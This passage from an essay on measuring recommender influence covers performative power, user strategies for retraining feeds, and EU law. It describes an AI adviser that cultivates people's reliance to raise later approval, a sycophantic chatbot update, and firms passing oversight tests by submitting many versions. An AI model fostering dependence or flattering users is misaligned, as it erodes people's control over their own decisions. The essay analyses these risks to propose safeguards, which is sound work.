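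Three days is sensible for someone who wants posts about a basketball game, but too short for someone who wants to stop seeing posts about an illness, because the system then goes back to relying on past behaviour, including clicks on posts it recommended. Trattner finds a similar problem with Instagram's reset, which clears the recommendations but then starts learning from clicks again. Someone who has rejected one inferred interest may want the system to keep learning about everything else without inferring that interest again. Trattner argues that platforms should distinguish a request to see less of a topic from a request to pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice. TikTok's topic controls, for instance, reduce how much of a subject people see without removing it.

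Users can also try to train a recommender through their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how hard this is. Each user has a deliberate side, which decides whether to accept a recommendation, and an impulsive side, which determines how long they stay. The algorithm is designed to keep them as long as possible. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting.

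Suppose this is Ana, and that she listens for 60 minutes on average once she accepts the singer but only 20 once she accepts calm music. If she always accepts both, the service will recommend the singer. If she accepts the singer with probability f, the service prefers calm music only when

60f < 20,

so she has to refuse the singer more than two thirds of the time. Each refusal costs her some music she would have enjoyed, and the benefit comes later. For example, if five refusals cost her one unit of enjoyment each and every better recommendation afterwards gains her a quarter of a unit, she needs 20 better recommendations to break even. Someone who thinks only ten recommendations ahead will give in.

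Shirali uses "the burden of alignment" to mean how far ahead users must look for the effort to be worthwhile. Users who look further ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they value, while the algorithm steers the rest towards what it is rewarded for. Ana's success also depends on other users, because the algorithm interprets her refusals partly by what it has learned from people like her. The burden can be large, but a signal that takes a little extra effort to send reduces it substantially. The signal could be a button that only tells the system that the user strongly dislikes a recommendation. People who want the singer have no reason to press it, so pressing it is good evidence about what Ana wants. She can also send the signal without giving up the music.

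A typed request on Facebook also takes some effort, so it could work the same way if the system gave it more weight than the clicks that follow. But the model assumes that Ana's interests stay fixed during a session and that she knows what they are. It explains how she could correct a service that is wrong about her interests, but not how she would notice that the service had changed them. Her strategy would also make the log harder to interpret, because a user who behaves strategically may skip a song to influence the algorithm rather than because she dislikes it. Shirali cites evidence that real users do behave strategically.

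The burden falls mainly on people who have time and know how the system works. Trattner points out that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

### Performative power

Outsiders need a way to measure influence without knowing how a recommender works or what its operator intends. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose one for use in competition policy, where regulators struggle to define the markets in which digital platforms compete. Performative power is the most that a firm could change a population through the actions available to it:

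P = maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the current data about person u, such as hours spent watching a kind of video, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the distance between them, and E averages over random outcomes. An action might be a new ranking algorithm, and the people can be viewers or the creators who adapt their videos to it.

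In the A/B example, 63% of people choose A when the system recommends A, and 33% choose A when it recommends B. Suppose the system now recommends A, its only alternative is to recommend B, and nobody reacts against a recommendation. Switching would then change the choices of 30 people in every 100, so the firm's performative power is 0.3.

Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out in the formula. If a new algorithm made half of viewers watch ten more minutes of politics a day and the other half ten fewer, average viewing would stay the same, but the formula would give ten minutes. An ordinary experiment compares group averages, so it would not detect these changes. It can still give a lower bound, because people must have changed, on average, by at least as much as the average did.

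An investigator can also get a lower bound from a single action, since the firm's most powerful action must have at least as large an effect. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the effect of an item's position on the page, which an investigator can estimate by comparing items that narrowly made a higher position with those that narrowly missed it. Researchers have already published such estimates for several platforms, so an outsider may not need to run an experiment. The review *Performative Prediction* adds that the measure can apply to a change a platform could make or to one it has already made.

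A lower bound can show that a firm has a lot of power but not that it has little, because an action nobody has tested might have a much larger effect. High performative power isn't proof of harm, since an app that persuades people to take their medicine would also score highly.

The measure does indicate which operators have most to gain from steering people. Hardt and colleagues split the loss from deploying a model into the loss on existing data and the change in loss that comes from altering the data. In the example of the coin whose bias responds to its forecast, a forecast of 70% gives the coin a 74% chance of heads. On data from those tosses, a forecast of 83.3% has an expected error of 0.201, worse than the 0.192 for a forecast of 74%, so the existing data give no reason to choose it. But announcing 83.3% changes the coin's bias, and the error falls to 0.183. The forecaster therefore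 gains 0.018 by steering the coin.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain this way. A firm with very little performative power can hardly do better than learn from existing data. In their economic model, personalisation increases performative power and competition reduces it. Two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none, but social networks are rarely perfect substitutes, because people want to be where their friends are.

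They also classify choosing a model by A/B testing as optimising its effect on people, even if nobody has modelled that effect. An operator that tests versions on users and keeps the most profitable one can therefore already profit from steering people.

### Advisers that people come to depend on

Performative power describes what a firm can do at one point in time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI adviser whose power grows as people use it. People are free to ignore the adviser, but that may not keep them safe, because they can lose the habit of overruling it even if their goals don't change. For example, someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may stop checking them because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

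In the model, a person follows the advice in a fraction ε of cases and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round,

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the latest message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose ε starts at 10%, η is always 0.1 and δ is 0.02. After ten rounds the person follows the advice 63% of the time, and the figure eventually levels off at 83%.

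Oberman measures a person's power by how well they can be sure of doing, however bad the advice is. In one example, a good decision is worth one point, a bad one is worth nothing, and the person always decides well when deciding alone. At the start, they can be sure of averaging at least 0.9 points per decision, but after ten rounds they can be sure of only 0.37. With a good adviser they may never actually lose any points, but they depend on the adviser staying good.

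An adviser that earns approval in each round may have a reason to cultivate this reliance. Doing so can reduce approval now and increase it later, so it is worthwhile only if the adviser's horizon is long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy never cultivates reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The reward is the same in both cases, so inspecting the reward alone would not reveal the difference.

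These results are a reason not to rely on certifying a system once, at launch. A certificate that influence is at most 10% would be correct on the first day but badly wrong ten rounds later. Oberman proves that such a certificate puts no useful limit on the eventual loss. Checking messages one by one can also fail, because a message can encourage reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to do anyway.

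A cap that holds throughout the relationship works better. A hospital could require doctors to decide half of their cases without the assistant, which would keep ε at or below 50% regardless of the assistant's output. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage reliance. Neither remedy restores what the person has already lost.

The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It also leaves out changes in what people want. A service that kept Ana's reliance below a cap could still change her taste in music.

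### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of the access they need. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks from their recommenders, and take steps to reduce them. The risks include harm to elections, children, and physical and mental wellbeing. Article 37 requires annual independent audits, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks.

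Other provisions give users more choice. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither gives users a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when judging whether a platform has met its legal duties towards children.

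An option without profiling helps people who want one, but it doesn't measure influence. The people who choose it may differ from those who don't, and in the experiment on X, people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had followed while using it. Researchers with access to internal records could estimate the effects of position on the page, or compare users whom the platform had already randomly assigned to different versions. The right to see records doesn't let them order new experiments, however, so they still depend on what the operator has chosen to test.

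Researchers may also struggle to get access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Digital Services Act that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. In November 2026 the Commission was still preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may deal with unfair personalisation. Trattner wants regulators to test whether user controls work as promised over time, for example by checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline.

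### Separation or integration

Supporters of separation want the people who measure a system's influence to have no part in choosing its recommendations. The ranking model then never receives an estimate it could exploit, and the people judging the influence don't benefit from the influence. But separating the software isn't enough if managers use the measurements to pick the version that brings people back most often.

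The measuring team also needs the authority to stop a release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic ChatGPT update, but the company released it anyway. A team inside the company can act quickly if it has a veto, but the company can take the veto away. An outside body is harder to overrule but usually has less data and gets it later.

The delay between assessments is the best argument for building the accounting into the model. The coding assistant that learns from its users can get a new version every five hours, or about 1,750 between one annual risk assessment and the next. By the time an assessor finds that a system has changed people's tastes, it is too late for a penalty to change them back. A model that estimated its own influence could respond within hours and detect when a recommendation affects one person much more than another.

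I think the recommendation system itself should account for the immediate effect of a recommendation on what people choose, because it needs an estimate of that effect to correct its own data. That correction doesn't remove the reward for causing slow changes in people's tastes or reliance on the system, so those changes should be measured outside it.

Separate measurement can be fast. An operator could continuously compare its users with a random group that receives a fixed older version of the system, and automatically suspend updates if the two groups differ too much. A regulator could set the limit and inspect the results, while the ranking model would receive neither. The comparison would detect only changes the operator had decided to measure, and the older version would also influence the people who receive it.

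A veto can also fail if a company submits many versions, because one may pass by luck. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of versions that change people too much. If a company submits 20 such versions, the chance at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could then release that version without anyone intending to cheat. The measuring team should therefore count every version submitted, including those that failed, and repeat the test on new people for any version that passes.
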